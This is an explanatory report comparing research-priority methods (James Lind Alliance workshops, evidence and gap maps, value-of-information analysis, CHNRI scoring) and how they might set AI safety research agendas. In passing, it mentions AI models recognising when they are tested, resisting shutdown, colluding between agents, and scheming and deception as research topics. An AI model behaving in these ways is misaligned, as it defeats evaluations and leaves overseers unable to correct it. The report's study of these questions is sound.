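The last stage is a workshop, usually lasting one day, for 12 to 30 patients, carers and clinicians. Researchers who do not treat patients may watch but not vote. Participants receive the shortlist beforehand, usually about 25 questions in random order, and rank all the questions at home. At the workshop they wear name badges without titles and split into three mixed groups, each with a facilitator from the Alliance.

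In each group, everyone in turn names the questions they consider most and least important, usually three of each, before open discussion begins. Hearing from everyone first, which the Alliance adapted from the Nominal Group Technique, stops confident speakers from setting the agenda. The facilitator sorts question cards into rough piles, and the group ranks them from first to last. The backs of the cards can show examples of the original answers and how patients and clinicians voted in the interim survey, to remind the group of people who are not in the room.

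The organisers then add up each question's positions in the three groups, and the question with the lowest total comes first. A question the groups place first, second and twelfth totals 15, so it ranks below one they place fifth, fifth and fourth, which totals 14. A low ranking from one group can therefore outweigh high rankings from the other two.

After lunch the participants form new groups, each with at least one person from every morning group, so someone can explain why a question ranked high or low elsewhere. The new groups start from the combined order, concentrate on the upper half, and rank the full list again. The organisers add up the positions a second time and lay out the cards, and all the participants discuss them until they agree on a Top 10. If they can't agree, the adviser can call a vote.

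A small number of people make the final choice, and the Alliance accepts that others on another day might choose differently. Participants need to be free and well enough to attend for the whole day. The autism partnership added a fourth facilitator so that groups could be smaller, and provided a quiet room. When the pandemic forced workshops online in 2020, the Alliance cut the shortlist to about 15 questions. It also dropped the closing full-group discussion, because facilitators rely on body language to see whether people agree. The online Top 10 therefore comes from the second round of group rankings, and participants have no final chance to correct it.

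In an interview study, *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) concluded that uncertainties about the process may influence which priorities emerge, and that partnerships should report these uncertainties along with the Top 10. In *Establishing a multistakeholder research agenda*, Jongsma and Milota (2022) recommend making specific plans to encourage dialogue between members, which suggests that bringing patients and clinicians together is not enough to produce it.

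### The type 2 diabetes partnership in numbers

The charity Diabetes UK led the type 2 diabetes partnership, which reported in 2017. The table shows the numbers at each stage for this partnership and the autism partnership.

| Stage | Type 2 diabetes | Autism |
|---|---|---|
| People answering the first survey | over 2,500 | 1,213 |
| Questions submitted | over 8,000 | 3,331 |
| Summary questions in the interim vote | 114 | 40 |
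| People voting | over 1,500 | 1,266 |
| Questions at the workshop | 24 | 25 |
| Final priorities | 10 | 10 |

There were about 70 submissions for every summary question on diabetes and more than 80 on autism, so most of the reduction happened while specialists sorted and merged the submissions, before anyone voted. The diabetes steering group worried that 114 questions were too many for a ballot, but kept them all because the response to the first survey suggested that people were interested enough to read them. It asked each voter to choose and rank ten.

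Patients and professionals disagreed so much that the group did not calculate a combined ranking. It shortlisted the 23 questions that had reached the top ten of at least one group of respondents. It then looked separately at the votes of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents, whose top ten added only one question, for a total of 24.

Partnerships usually take 12 to 18 months according to the James Lind Alliance, and Whiting puts the average at about 18. The guidebook gives costs in working days because partnerships differ so much in what they get for free. It lists 10 days for the adviser, 20 to 30 for the information specialist, and at least one or two days a week for a coordinator, which comes to about 80 to 200 days over 12 to 18 months. That excludes the lead's time, two extra facilitators for the workshop, travel, the venue and any payments to patients. The diabetes partnership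 had 8,000 submissions to sort, so it probably needed at least 200 days. *Setting up a Priority Setting Partnership* (James Lind Alliance, 2023) describes the check against existing evidence as one of the most labour-intensive stages.

The organisers must then turn the Top 10 into questions precise enough to study and persuade someone to fund the research. According to *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020), these steps are newer and much less developed than the rest of the process.

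### How the IAPS survey built its list

O'Brien and colleagues drew their list from published research and specialists' comments, finalised it before anyone rated it, and did not invite questions from outside the field. They acknowledge that they used their own judgement to decide which suggestions to adopt, and that this may have biased the selection.

O'Brien and colleagues also recruited raters mainly through each area's key publications, so there would have been no authors to invite for a problem nobody had written about. Respondents could name missing areas in a text box at the end of each category, but nobody could rate these suggestions because the list was already fixed. When some categories received few ratings, the team invited 45 more experts in February 2025, much as a steering group directs publicity at people who have not answered. The extra invitations improved the ratings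 but could not add areas to the list.

They also had no equivalent of the Alliance's check, which would be hard to copy because it relies on many systematic reviews. The three-year limit would be far too long for AI safety, since a review of safety tests from 2023 would mostly describe models that developers have replaced.

One advantage of the IAPS approach is that its areas are specific enough for a funder to act on, whereas a Top 10 usually needs further work. Another is that specialists can name problems outsiders are unlikely to think of, such as managing the cryptographic keys that protect model weights. O'Brien and colleagues could have kept these advantages and still collected new questions by running the text box as a separate first round, then merging the suggestions into the list before anyone rated it. Gekker and colleagues came closer to this by letting workshop participants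 add projects before scoring.

### Who would be the patients and clinicians of AI safety

Patients are useful to a partnership because they have lived with a harm and do not choose the research on it, and clinicians are useful because they regularly have to act without knowing the right answer. AI safety has no obvious equivalent of either group, though there are several candidates.

People already harmed by AI systems have the strongest claim to the role that patients play. Examples are people tricked out of money by a cloned voice and women whose faces appear in fabricated sexual images. Victims' charities and consumer groups could reach them, as patient organisations reach patients in medicine. But some victims never learn that an AI system was involved. Many would also ask for compensation or better policing, and the information specialist would remove these requests because they are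 not research questions. Victims' experience also provides little information about harms that have not yet happened, which are the main concern of much AI safety research.

The Alliance allows partnerships to count people at risk of a condition as patients, and by that standard almost everyone qualifies. The oral and dental health partnership still struggled to attract respondents, perhaps because people did not think of themselves as patients unless they had had a dental problem. Members of the public would probably feel even less qualified to speak about losing control of AI. Organisers could brief them first, but whoever wrote the briefing would influence the answers.

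Many victims of a lasting catastrophe caused by AI would be people not yet born, so others would have to speak for them. Carers often do this for patients, but a carer knows the patient, who can often object. Nobody can check whether a campaigner represents future people correctly.

The clinicians' role is easier to fill. A hospital's IT manager may have to decide whether to let an AI agent read patient records, and a bank's fraud investigator may have to judge whether a caller's voice is real. Both regularly face the kind of doubt the Alliance asks clinicians to recall. But their employers may forbid them to describe incidents, and they know current products better than future ones.

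Safety staff at AI companies know the newest models and advise on their release, but they are also researchers, and their employers sell the models. The Alliance bars groups with a commercial interest from setting priorities, though it has let members of businesses such as high-street pharmacies sit on steering groups without voting. AI companies could join on the same terms.

A partnership also needs both sides to accept that the problem exists. Staley and colleagues describe a partnership on chronic Lyme disease, whose origin and treatment are disputed. The patient organisation could not recruit a single clinical researcher to the steering group, and the lead reported that some seemed to think the exercise should not happen. AI researchers who consider loss of control an imaginary risk could likewise refuse to join a partnership on it.

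For fraud, fabricated images or overreliance on chatbots, a partnership could run almost as the guidebook describes, with victims in the patients' role and front-line staff in the clinicians'. Nobody has experienced loss of control over AI as a patient experiences an illness, and a public vote on it would mostly measure how worried people are. For this risk, an open survey of people who deploy AI systems and deal with their failures would be more useful, even without a workshop or a Top 10, because it could collect questions missing from the published literature.

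## Mapping the existing studies: evidence and gap maps

The information specialist in a James Lind Alliance partnership checks questions one by one for existing answers, while researchers making an evidence and gap map start with the studies. They collect the research on a whole subject, sort it into a grid, and look for squares with few studies or none. The rows are usually interventions, such as cash payments or vaccines, and the columns are outcomes, such as school attendance or deaths. Clicking a square brings up the studies that measured that intervention's effect on that outcome.

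Two organisations have written guidance on the method. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) funds evaluations of development programmes in poorer countries, and *3ie evidence gap maps* (Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017) describes how it uses maps to decide what to fund. The Campbell Collaboration, an international network that publishes reviews of research on social policy, gives its instructions in *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020).

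### How researchers make a map

The team first chooses the row and column headings, known as the framework. White and colleagues call this the most important stage and often the hardest. They advise borrowing a classification that people in the field already accept, as the makers of a map on disability did with a World Health Organization scheme. If none exists, the team drafts headings from funders' strategy documents and tests them on funders, practitioners and researchers. Together the headings should cover the whole subject, and each study should have one obvious place. White and colleagues recommend four to six row headings and four to six column headings, each with four to six subdivisions. The people consulted usually want more, because they hope to see their own programme named. Their advice in that case is to widen an existing category rather than add a new one.

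The team then searches several databases, extracts the individual studies from existing reviews, and checks registers for ongoing studies. A Campbell map may require screening 15,000 to 30,000 records, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a typical systematic review.

Coders assign each eligible study to its row and column in the grid, and note its design, its country and the people it covered so that readers can filter by these details. They do not normally record whether the intervention worked, so a square with many studies may belong to an intervention that failed in all of them.

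Campbell recommends rating the quality of every study but does not require it. 3ie rates only the systematic reviews, because a careful appraisal of one evaluation takes two to four hours and a map may include hundreds. In the finished 3ie grid, grey bubbles stand for individual evaluations and coloured ones for reviews, with green, orange and red showing high, medium and low confidence. Larger bubbles mean more studies. 3ie estimates that a map takes three to six months to produce, and Campbell estimates six to twelve.

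One of 3ie's maps covers more than 150 studies of programmes on adolescents' sexual and reproductive health in low- and middle-income countries. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American funder, paid for the map to help set its own research priorities. The work began with defining "adolescent" and "reproductive health programs". Snilstveit and colleagues report that filtering the map for girls, boys or very young adolescents reveals large gaps that are not visible in the full grid.

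Counts of studies can also mislead, because one study can produce several entries. In Campbell's map on homelessness, about 20 entries come from a single study of a housing programme in five Canadian cities. White and colleagues recommend separating papers from studies, though they admit this is difficult with so many entries. Readers still have to open the papers to learn what they found, and *Evidence and Gap Maps* (2021), a working paper on the method, notes that many decision-makers lack the time or skill to do so.

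### Why an empty square is not yet a priority

Snilstveit and colleagues distinguish an absolute gap, where few or no evaluations exist, from a synthesis gap, where many evaluations exist but there is no recent, sound review of them. A funder who finds a synthesis gap should pay for a review, which costs far less than repeating the evaluations.

An absolute gap is harder to interpret because most grids have many of them. White and colleagues recommend a grid of at least 20 rows and 20 columns, or 400 squares. Even if 150 studies each filled a different square, 250 would still be empty, which is too many to treat each one as a reason for a new study.

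Some squares on an evidence and gap map are empty because the question is unimportant, such as how a weapons filter affects a chatbot's spelling. Others are empty because theory already settles the question. For example, a filter that runs on a company's own servers cannot stop someone who has downloaded the model and runs it at home, so an experiment would add nothing. Others are empty because researchers cannot yet answer the question, such as whether a training method would keep a system far more capable than any existing one under control. A square may also look empty only because the search missed the relevant studies.

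The grid cannot distinguish these cases from neglected questions worth studying. 3ie's *Evidence gap maps* says that the maps do not provide recommendations for policy or practice. When 3ie mapped research on agricultural risk, it found little on how to persuade farmers to take up insurance, and it used British aid money to fund 14 studies to fill the gap. 3ie and its funder had to judge for themselves that research on farmers' insurance was worth funding.

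### Putting a number on a gap

Health economists have a method for part of that judgement, called value-of-information analysis. It treats research as worth paying for only if the result could change a decision. The upper limit on what any study of a question could be worth is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = expected payoff when the truth is known before choosing − expected payoff of the best choice made now

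Suppose a company wants to stop people from using its chatbot to plan attacks. It can install an automatic filter or pay staff to review suspicious requests. It estimates a 30 per cent chance that attackers can get round the filter. The table gives invented payoffs in millions of dollars, calculated as harm prevented minus cost.

| Option | Filter holds (70%) | Attackers beat the filter (30%) | Expected payoff |
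|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic filter | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| Human review | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If the company had to choose today, it would install the filter and expect a payoff of $76 million. If it first learned whether the filter holds, it would install the filter when it does and use human review when it doesn't, for an expected payoff of $91 million (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70). The EVPI is the difference, $15 million, and no study of the filter can be worth more than that to this company.

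Real studies can give wrong answers. Suppose a test of the filter is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the filter works. The test would indicate failure with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the company would then switch to human review. Otherwise it would keep the filter, correctly in 56 per cent of all cases and wrongly in 6 per cent. The expected payoff is 0.38 × 70 + 0.56 × 100 + 0.06 × 20 = $83.8 million, which is $7.8 million more than without the test. A test that is right 60 per cent of the time adds only $0.6 million. In AI safety, models can sometimes recognise a test, so a badly designed study of an important question may be worth almost nothing.

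The calculation also shows why many empty squares do not matter. If human review earned the company only $10 million, the company would install the filter whatever a study found, and the EVPI would be zero. Greater danger may also add little to the value of research. Suppose a beaten filter led to a loss of $1 billion instead of a gain of $20 million. The company would choose human review, and the EVPI would rise only from $15 million to $21 million, the value of finding out that the cheaper filter is safe. Research on a catastrophic risk is worth much more when no safe option is available, or when the safe option is so expensive that nobody will adopt it without proof that it is needed.

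In medicine, analysts can often take the probabilities from earlier trials and multiply the value per patient by the number of patients affected. In AI safety, both the probabilities and the payoffs would mostly be expert guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. If the company put the chance of failure at 5 per cent instead of 30, the EVPI would fall from $15 million to $2.5 million. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues provided some of these inputs by assigning probabilities to levels of harm, with and without countermeasures. But its members did not estimate what particular countermeasures would cost or how a study would change anyone's choice between them.

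### Maps of AI safety research

Researchers published several maps of the AI safety literature in 2025 and 2026, most of which sort papers by topic rather than by intervention and outcome. The closest to a 3ie grid is *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), which reviews empirical research on young people and AI and maps risks against countermeasures. It also separates observations from participants' fears, researchers' predictions and claims taken from earlier work, so readers can tell what kind of claims fill a crowded cell. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews mainly peer-reviewed papers to identify the risks they address and the remedies they propose.

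Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva used one language model to pick out 8,374 candidates on AI safety or AI ethics from the titles and abstracts, and another to code the candidates in detail, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Three topics made up 72 per cent of the safety papers: interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally (761 papers); red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (422); and training models to behave as intended (398). Scheming and deception had 14 papers, tests for dangerous capabilities had 11, and biological risk had one.

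These figures look bad beside the IAPS survey, whose respondents ranked tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers second and tests for deception third, but the way Silva built the map accounts for some of the contrast. Silva left out preprints, journals, workshops, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test for a dangerous ability would often appear. Silva also gave each paper only one main topic, so an attack that tricked a model into giving weapons advice might count as red-teaming. The AI companies that run many of these tests often describe them in reports published with a new model, or keep them private. An empty square may therefore represent a question that a company has already studied.

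Silva also recorded the kind of evidence each paper used. About 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, about 1 per cent studied people, and 0.8 per cent drew on systems in actual use. Among ethics papers, 10.5 per cent studied people. None of the ten conferences specialises in how people use computers, so Silva probably missed some studies of people. However, experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also complained of a shortage of such studies, and one said that the studies needed for AI policy do not exist yet. Together, the two sources are stronger evidence of a gap than either is alone.

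The size of the field depends on the definition used. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. Silva found that this classification agreed closely with Silva's own on ethics, but that Silva's safety class was narrower, because Roytburg and Miller include work on robustness and on explaining models' decisions.

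Definitions can also create gaps. Silva tested whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found no safety paper that named a Black community. The coding rules classify most research on social bias as ethics, so, as Silva acknowledges, they partly cause the shortage of safety papers on race. Silva therefore checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, however they were classified, and found only three that described racial harm in the language of safety.

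Blog posts are also missing, which matters in a field where researchers often announce ideas online first. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes them, but its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. They group work into research agendas and judge which problems each agenda would help to solve. They link 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, and six to the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist being shut down or changed. These counts don't measure the amount or quality of work in each agenda.

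Few of the maps rate study quality. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a start, with a protocol for scoring at least 30 papers in four areas on five yes-or-no signs of good practice. The papers did best at stating their limitations. Outside a few specialist groups, hardly any tested the worst case, and none did so in the samples on interpretability and on training with human feedback.

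Any map of AI safety goes out of date quickly. Campbell recommends updating a map every year, which is enough in most fields. In AI safety, however, Silva counted 34 papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so a map that stopped at the end of 2024 would have missed 59 per cent of the papers published by the end of 2025. The categories change too. In early 2025, after O'Brien and colleagues had fixed their 105 areas, researchers reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.

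### Where a map can replace expert opinion

An evidence and gap map can replace experts' impressions of how much work exists on a problem. Gekker and colleagues needed an estimate of this for their cost-effectiveness formula, where a project's score doubles if they overlook the only group working on the problem. A systematic search with published rules would make such errors rarer and easier for outsiders to find, although it would still miss private work.

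Tractability is different, because it depends on the results of past attempts. A problem with 400 papers in its square may be nearly solved or may remain unsolved despite all that work, and a map that leaves out results doesn't show which. Experts who know the papers can tell, at least roughly. Organisers could show them the counts before they rate tractability, so that a low mark reflects the problem's difficulty and not a mistaken belief that nobody has worked on it.

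A map can only prompt a second look at whether a gap is important. The sources agree about research on how several AI agents interact. Silva found 19 papers on it, and the IAPS respondents placed every such area in their top 30. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes the data on collusion and linked failures between agents as limited. Together, these sources give a funder better grounds for acting on this gap than the paper count or the ratings alone.

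Experts also have to supply the map's headings. A map of AI safety in 2020 might well have had no column for collusion between agents, so its readers would not have seen a gap in the research on that topic.

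## Scoring research ideas against criteria: the CHNRI method

With an evidence and gap map, experts still have to judge which gaps matter. The CHNRI method breaks that judgement into a few narrow questions. Each expert answers them for every idea, judging, for example, whether a study could settle it and whether the result would reach patients. The organisers then average the answers, so no expert has to say which idea is best.

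The CHNRI method is named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, a project of the Global Forum for Health Research in Geneva. Igor Rudan of the University of Edinburgh led the specialists who developed it in 2005 and 2006 with World Bank money. They designed it for child health research, but it spread quickly. Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, counts more than 200 published exercises, on subjects that include dementia, cholera and schooling. Rudan and his collaborators have also written much of the literature evaluating the method, often in a journal he co-edits, so their counts of what organisers did are more reliable than their lists of the method's advantages.

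### From context to ranking

A small management team starts by agreeing the context with the funders or policymakers who want the exercise. Rudan (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, lists five elements of context: the population, the disease burden, the geographic limits, the time by which results should arrive, and the funder's attitude to risk. These choices can strongly affect which research ideas score well. *Setting Research Priorities To Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Diarrhoea by 2015* concentrated on deaths, in line with a United Nations goal. It noted that this focus was not meant to play down the illness diarrhoea causes in children who survive, but a study of that illness would have had little chance of scoring well.

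The team then chooses the criteria. The five standard ones follow research from the study itself to its effect on a population:

- Answerability: could researchers answer the question with a feasible and ethical study?
- Effectiveness: would the answer lead to an intervention that works?
- Deliverability: could health services deliver the intervention, afford it and keep it going?
- Burden reduction: how much disease could the intervention prevent at most?
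- Equity: would it help disadvantaged people at least as much as others?

Organisers can replace any of these criteria. Rudan suggests about twenty possible ones, including the chance of publication in a leading journal, fit with political priorities and the prospect of a lucrative patent, and warns that they will conflict. A drug company and a health ministry could follow the same steps with different criteria and reach opposite rankings.

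Next, the team invites researchers to send in their own ideas, usually by email. To keep the list broad, it sorts them into four types of research: describing a health problem, delivering existing treatments better, improving those treatments, and discovering new ones. It also sorts them by breadth, since a five-year programme is hard to compare with a question that one paper could answer. Gekker and colleagues had no such rule for their mixed list of projects. The team merges duplicates and usually keeps no more than 200 ideas. A few people control the wording at this stage, as with the James Lind Alliance's summary questions.

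In a CHNRI exercise, experts write the list of research ideas before anyone scores it. O'Brien and colleagues report that respondents to the IAPS survey suggested 16 further research directions, which a CHNRI exercise would have included in the scoring. Some organisers have also begun to use AI in this process. Rudan and Peige Song compared experts' priorities for pandemic preparedness with ChatGPT's and found close similarities and some differences. The similarities are weak evidence that the priorities are right, because ChatGPT learned from what such experts had published.

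The experts then score every idea on every criterion, working alone and without seeing one another's answers. Rudan prefers this to the Delphi method, arguing that organisers or people with strong opinions can sway the others between Delphi rounds. However, he describes Delphi as a series of small-group discussions, while Saeri and colleagues ran an anonymous version. Independent scoring also lacks Delphi's second round, in which experts can catch misreadings.

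Finally, people outside the research community can say how much each criterion should count. The organisers apply these weights and publish a table of every idea's score on each criterion. Rudan compares the table to information about companies on a stock market, because funders can see the strengths and weaknesses of each option and choose for themselves.

### The arithmetic

A scorer answers "yes" (1 point), "not sure" (0.5) or "no" (0) for each idea and criterion, and leaves the space blank if they do not know enough to judge. The organisers calculate:

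criterion score = 100 × points given ÷ number of scorers who answered

priority score = sum of criterion scores ÷ number of criteria

weighted priority score = sum of (weight × criterion score) ÷ sum of weights

They also report average expert agreement, which is the share of scorers who gave the most common answer on each criterion, averaged across the criteria.

Suppose ten scorers judge two ideas for reducing deaths from childhood pneumonia. One is to develop a new vaccine, and the other is to study how rural clinics could start using pulse oximeters, clip-on devices that measure oxygen in the blood. The answers below are invented.

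| Criterion | Vaccine: yes / not sure / no | Vaccine score | Oximeters: yes / not sure / no | Oximeter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 5 / 2 / 3 | 60 | 9 / 0 / 1 | 90 |
| Effectiveness | 7 / 2 / 1 | 80 | 6 / 2 / 2 | 70 |
| Deliverability | 4 / 4 / 2 | 60 | 7 / 2 / 1 | 80 |
| Burden reduction | 8 / 2 / 0 | 90 | 3 / 4 / 3 | 50 |
| Equity | 6 / 0 / 4 | 60 | 8 / 0 / 2 | 80 |
| Priority score | | 70 | | 74 |

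The oximeter study wins by four points. Average expert agreement is 0.68 for the oximeters and 0.60 for the vaccine.

Applying weights from a real survey reverses the order, even though the scorers' answers stay the same. In that survey, an international network of researchers, policymakers and health workers gave burden reduction a weight of 1.75 and the other four criteria weights between 0.86 and 0.96. With 0.9 for each of those four, the vaccine scores (0.9 × 260 + 1.75 × 90) ÷ 5.35 = 73.2 and the oximeters score (0.9 × 320 + 1.75 × 50) ÷ 5.35 = 70.2.

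Rudan calls the scores a measure of "collective optimism", and they are not probabilities. If all ten scorers think an idea is slightly more likely than not to work, and all tick "yes", it gets 100. If six scorers are certain another idea will work and four think its chances are just below even, it may get only 60. The answers on burden reduction record how many scorers expect a substantial effect, not how large they expect it to be. Gekker and colleagues' steep scale for importance keeps some information about size.

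A small exercise by Rudan, Agrawal and colleagues shows how organisers can misread the agreement figure. They used the method to help allocate funds within RESPIRE, a British-funded programme on lung disease in Bangladesh, India, Malaysia and Pakistan. Investigators proposed 37 projects, and 26 of the 65 people invited scored them on ten criteria. Scores ranged from 71.2 to 91.9. Eight projects had agreement below 0.5, and the RESPIRE team took this as a sign of strong disagreement.

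One of the eight, a study of haze and breathing problems in Malaysia, scored 87.0 with agreement of 0.40. To average 87, at least 74 per cent of the answers must have been favourable, since every other answer adds at most half a point, so the agreement figure cannot be based only on the people who answered. Most likely, it counts blanks in the total number of scorers. If so, many people felt unable to judge the haze study, and those who did mostly liked it. The same arithmetic applies to seven of the eight projects. Such projects need a fuller description more than a debate, and some scorers said afterwards that more detail might have changed their scores.

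Song and her colleague Yajie Zhu have since proposed a different agreement measure:

agreement = exp(sum of p × ln p)

Here p is the share of scorers giving each answer, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The original measure uses only the most common answer, so it gives 0.6 to both the vaccine's equity score (6 / 0 / 4) and the oximeters' effectiveness score (6 / 2 / 2). The new measure gives 0.51 and 0.39, because the second set of answers is more spread out. But it doesn't account for how far apart the answers are, so a panel with six "yes" and four "no" answers scores higher for agreement than one with six "yes", two "unsure" and two "no".

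### How organisers have changed the method

In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017) reviewed the first 50 published exercises. More than 3,000 experts had sent in about 10,000 ideas. After merging and cutting, 4,282 ideas remained, and 2,403 people scored them. The average exercise had 86 ideas and 48 scorers. Rudan considers 45 to 55 scorers enough for a stable ranking.

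The earliest organisers used the standard criteria, but by 2016 more than two-thirds of all exercises had departed from them. Twenty-eight exercises used five criteria, though not always the standard five, while six used fewer and 16 used more, with a maximum of 13. Equity was the most common criterion, used in 43 exercises, and effectiveness was the least common of the standard five, used in 35. Organisers most often added low cost, sustainability, acceptability and feasibility, each in 11 exercises.

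Rudan and colleagues welcome these changes as proof of flexibility, and a criterion that suits child mortality may well be useless for education. But when the priority score is a plain average, choosing the criteria also sets the weights. Burden reduction counts for 20 per cent of the standard score. In the RESPIRE exercise it counted for 10 per cent, while answerability, feasibility and affordability, which all concern whether the project can succeed, made up 30 per cent. Practicality therefore counted three times as much as the amount of disease prevented, though nobody voted for that weighting. Because the criteria differ between exercises, a score of 80 in one doesn't mean the same as a score of 80 in another.

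The top-ranked research also varied with the time frame. Thirty-seven of the 50 exercises sought results within ten years, and research on delivering existing treatments often ranked highest in them. Discovery research ranked high when organisers allowed more than ten years and few treatments existed, as with dementia. Experts ranked descriptive research first when a health problem was poorly understood. These patterns come from comparing exercises on different subjects, so they do not isolate the effect of the time frame. That would require scoring the same list of ideas under two time frames.

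The IAPS ranking, which used a two-year window, fits the same patterns. Forecasting and testing AI capabilities, which is descriptive work on a poorly understood problem, ranked above theory, but theory might well have ranked higher over a 15-year window.

### Who sets the weights

The designers of the CHNRI method meant experts to judge what a line of research is likely to achieve, and a wider group of patients, carers, health workers and members of the public to decide which achievements matter most. Most organisers left out the wider group. Rudan and colleagues found no outside stakeholders in 37 of the 50 exercises, and Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues, who reviewed the same period, counted 38. Organisers who skip this step still weight the criteria, because a plain average counts them all equally.

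Of the 12 exercises that Yoshida and colleagues counted as involving stakeholders, five borrowed their weights from the network survey used in the worked example. The other seven consulted groups of their own, usually of 20 to 70 people, and often filled them with researchers and officials. In most of these, people ranked the criteria from 1 (most important) to 5, and the organisers converted the ranks:

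weight = 3 ÷ mean rank

Three is the mean rank a criterion would have if people valued all five equally. A criterion with a mean rank of 2.47 gets a weight of 1.21, so it counts for 21 per cent more than it would under equal weights. Different groups produced different weights:

| Criterion | Global mental health | Child health in South Africa | Animal-borne disease in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
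| Effectiveness | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Deliverability | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| Burden reduction | 1.17 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| Equity | 0.91 | 1.30 | 0.83 |

The South African group put equity first, which Yoshida and colleagues link to the country's history of inequality. With its weights, the oximeters in the worked example would score 74.1 and the vaccine 69.6, a slightly wider gap than without weights. The groups were too small to represent their countries, but they show that people don't choose equal weights when asked.

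The weights have hardly changed the rankings. The top 20 ideas in South Africa were the same with and without them, and so were the top 15 in India. This is partly because most weights are close to 1, and partly because ideas that do well on one criterion often do well on others. In the RESPIRE exercise, the top project beat the bottom one on all ten criteria, so no set of weights could have reversed their order. Weights matter when projects with different strengths have similar overall scores. Two RESPIRE projects tied on 88.6, one to introduce pulse oximeters in clinics and one to plan a survey of chronic lung disease. The oximeters led by 18 points on effectiveness, and the survey led by 13 on whether other countries could adopt it. Yoshida and colleagues think it is premature to conclude from so few cases that stakeholders make no difference.

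Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues tried to reach the public directly by paying 1,051 people in 73 countries $1.75 each, through the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate the importance of 15 criteria that organisers had used. Respondents who worked or studied in health gave lower ratings than the rest to reducing disease (an average of 4.20 against 4.49) and higher ratings to respect for local beliefs (3.62 against 2.94). The average rating for respect for local beliefs was 3.64 in South Asia and 2.70 in Europe and Central Asia. There was a similar gap between regions on whether treatments can be adapted to different groups. The question's wording may explain part of that gap, because its example was medicines made from cows, and 70 per cent of the South Asian respondents were Hindu.

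Wazny and colleagues offer these ratings to future organisers, with a formula that turns them into weights by dividing each criterion's mean rating by the sum of the means. For the standard criteria, the five mean ratings lie between 4.32 and 4.42, so each criterion gets between 19.8 and 20.2 per cent of the weight, which is practically the same as no weighting. The South African ranks give a wider spread, from 16 to 25 per cent. The James Lind Alliance gave up rating scales because the scores bunched together in the same way. An organiser who wants outsiders to have any influence should ask them to rank the criteria or to divide a fixed sum between them.

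Stakeholders can also set thresholds, the minimum scores an idea must reach on a criterion to count as a priority. With a threshold of 80 for equity, the vaccine in the worked example would drop out whatever its other scores. Organisers have rarely used thresholds, and when they did, people set them at around 25 to 30, so low that almost every idea passed. Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to the unit, "collective optimism", because few people can say how much of it is enough.

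### Averaging and multiplying

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied importance by tractability where CHNRI organisers would have averaged them. The difference between the two rules is easy to calculate. If m is the average of the two ratings and d is half the gap between them, then:

promise score = m² − d²

Averaging ignores the gap, while multiplying subtracts a penalty that grows with its square. The table shows six areas from the IAPS survey.

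| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Average | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 4.21 | 17.63 |
| Understanding how LLMs reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4.25 | 17.50 |
| How fine-tuning changes a model | 4.00 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 15.00 |
| Building values into LLMs | 4.25 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 14.88 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 3.88 | 14.63 |
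| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 13.06 |

Three of the areas have the same average rating but different promise scores, and the score is lower when the ratings are further apart. Research on how LLMs reason got the maximum rating for importance and has a higher average than multi-agent safety, but the product of its ratings is slightly lower. Access control has the widest gap between ratings, two points, which makes its promise score one point lower than equal ratings with the same average would give.

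The choice of rule made little difference to the IAPS ranking. If O'Brien and colleagues had averaged the two ratings instead of multiplying them, none of their 32 leading areas would have moved more than four places within that group. Confidential computing would have moved the most, from 23rd to a tie for 19th. Access control would have ranked below all 32 under either rule, because its tractability rating is low enough to put it there even with averaging. The rules agree because the leading areas all have fairly high ratings for both importance and tractability. The scale also starts at 1, so multiplying still gives an area with the lowest tractability rating a fifth of the score it would get with the highest.

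The results of averaging and multiplying can differ much more on the CHNRI scale, because it starts at 0. An idea that scores 0 for answerability and 100 on the other four criteria averages a respectable 80 even though nobody can do the study, while multiplying its five scores gives 0.

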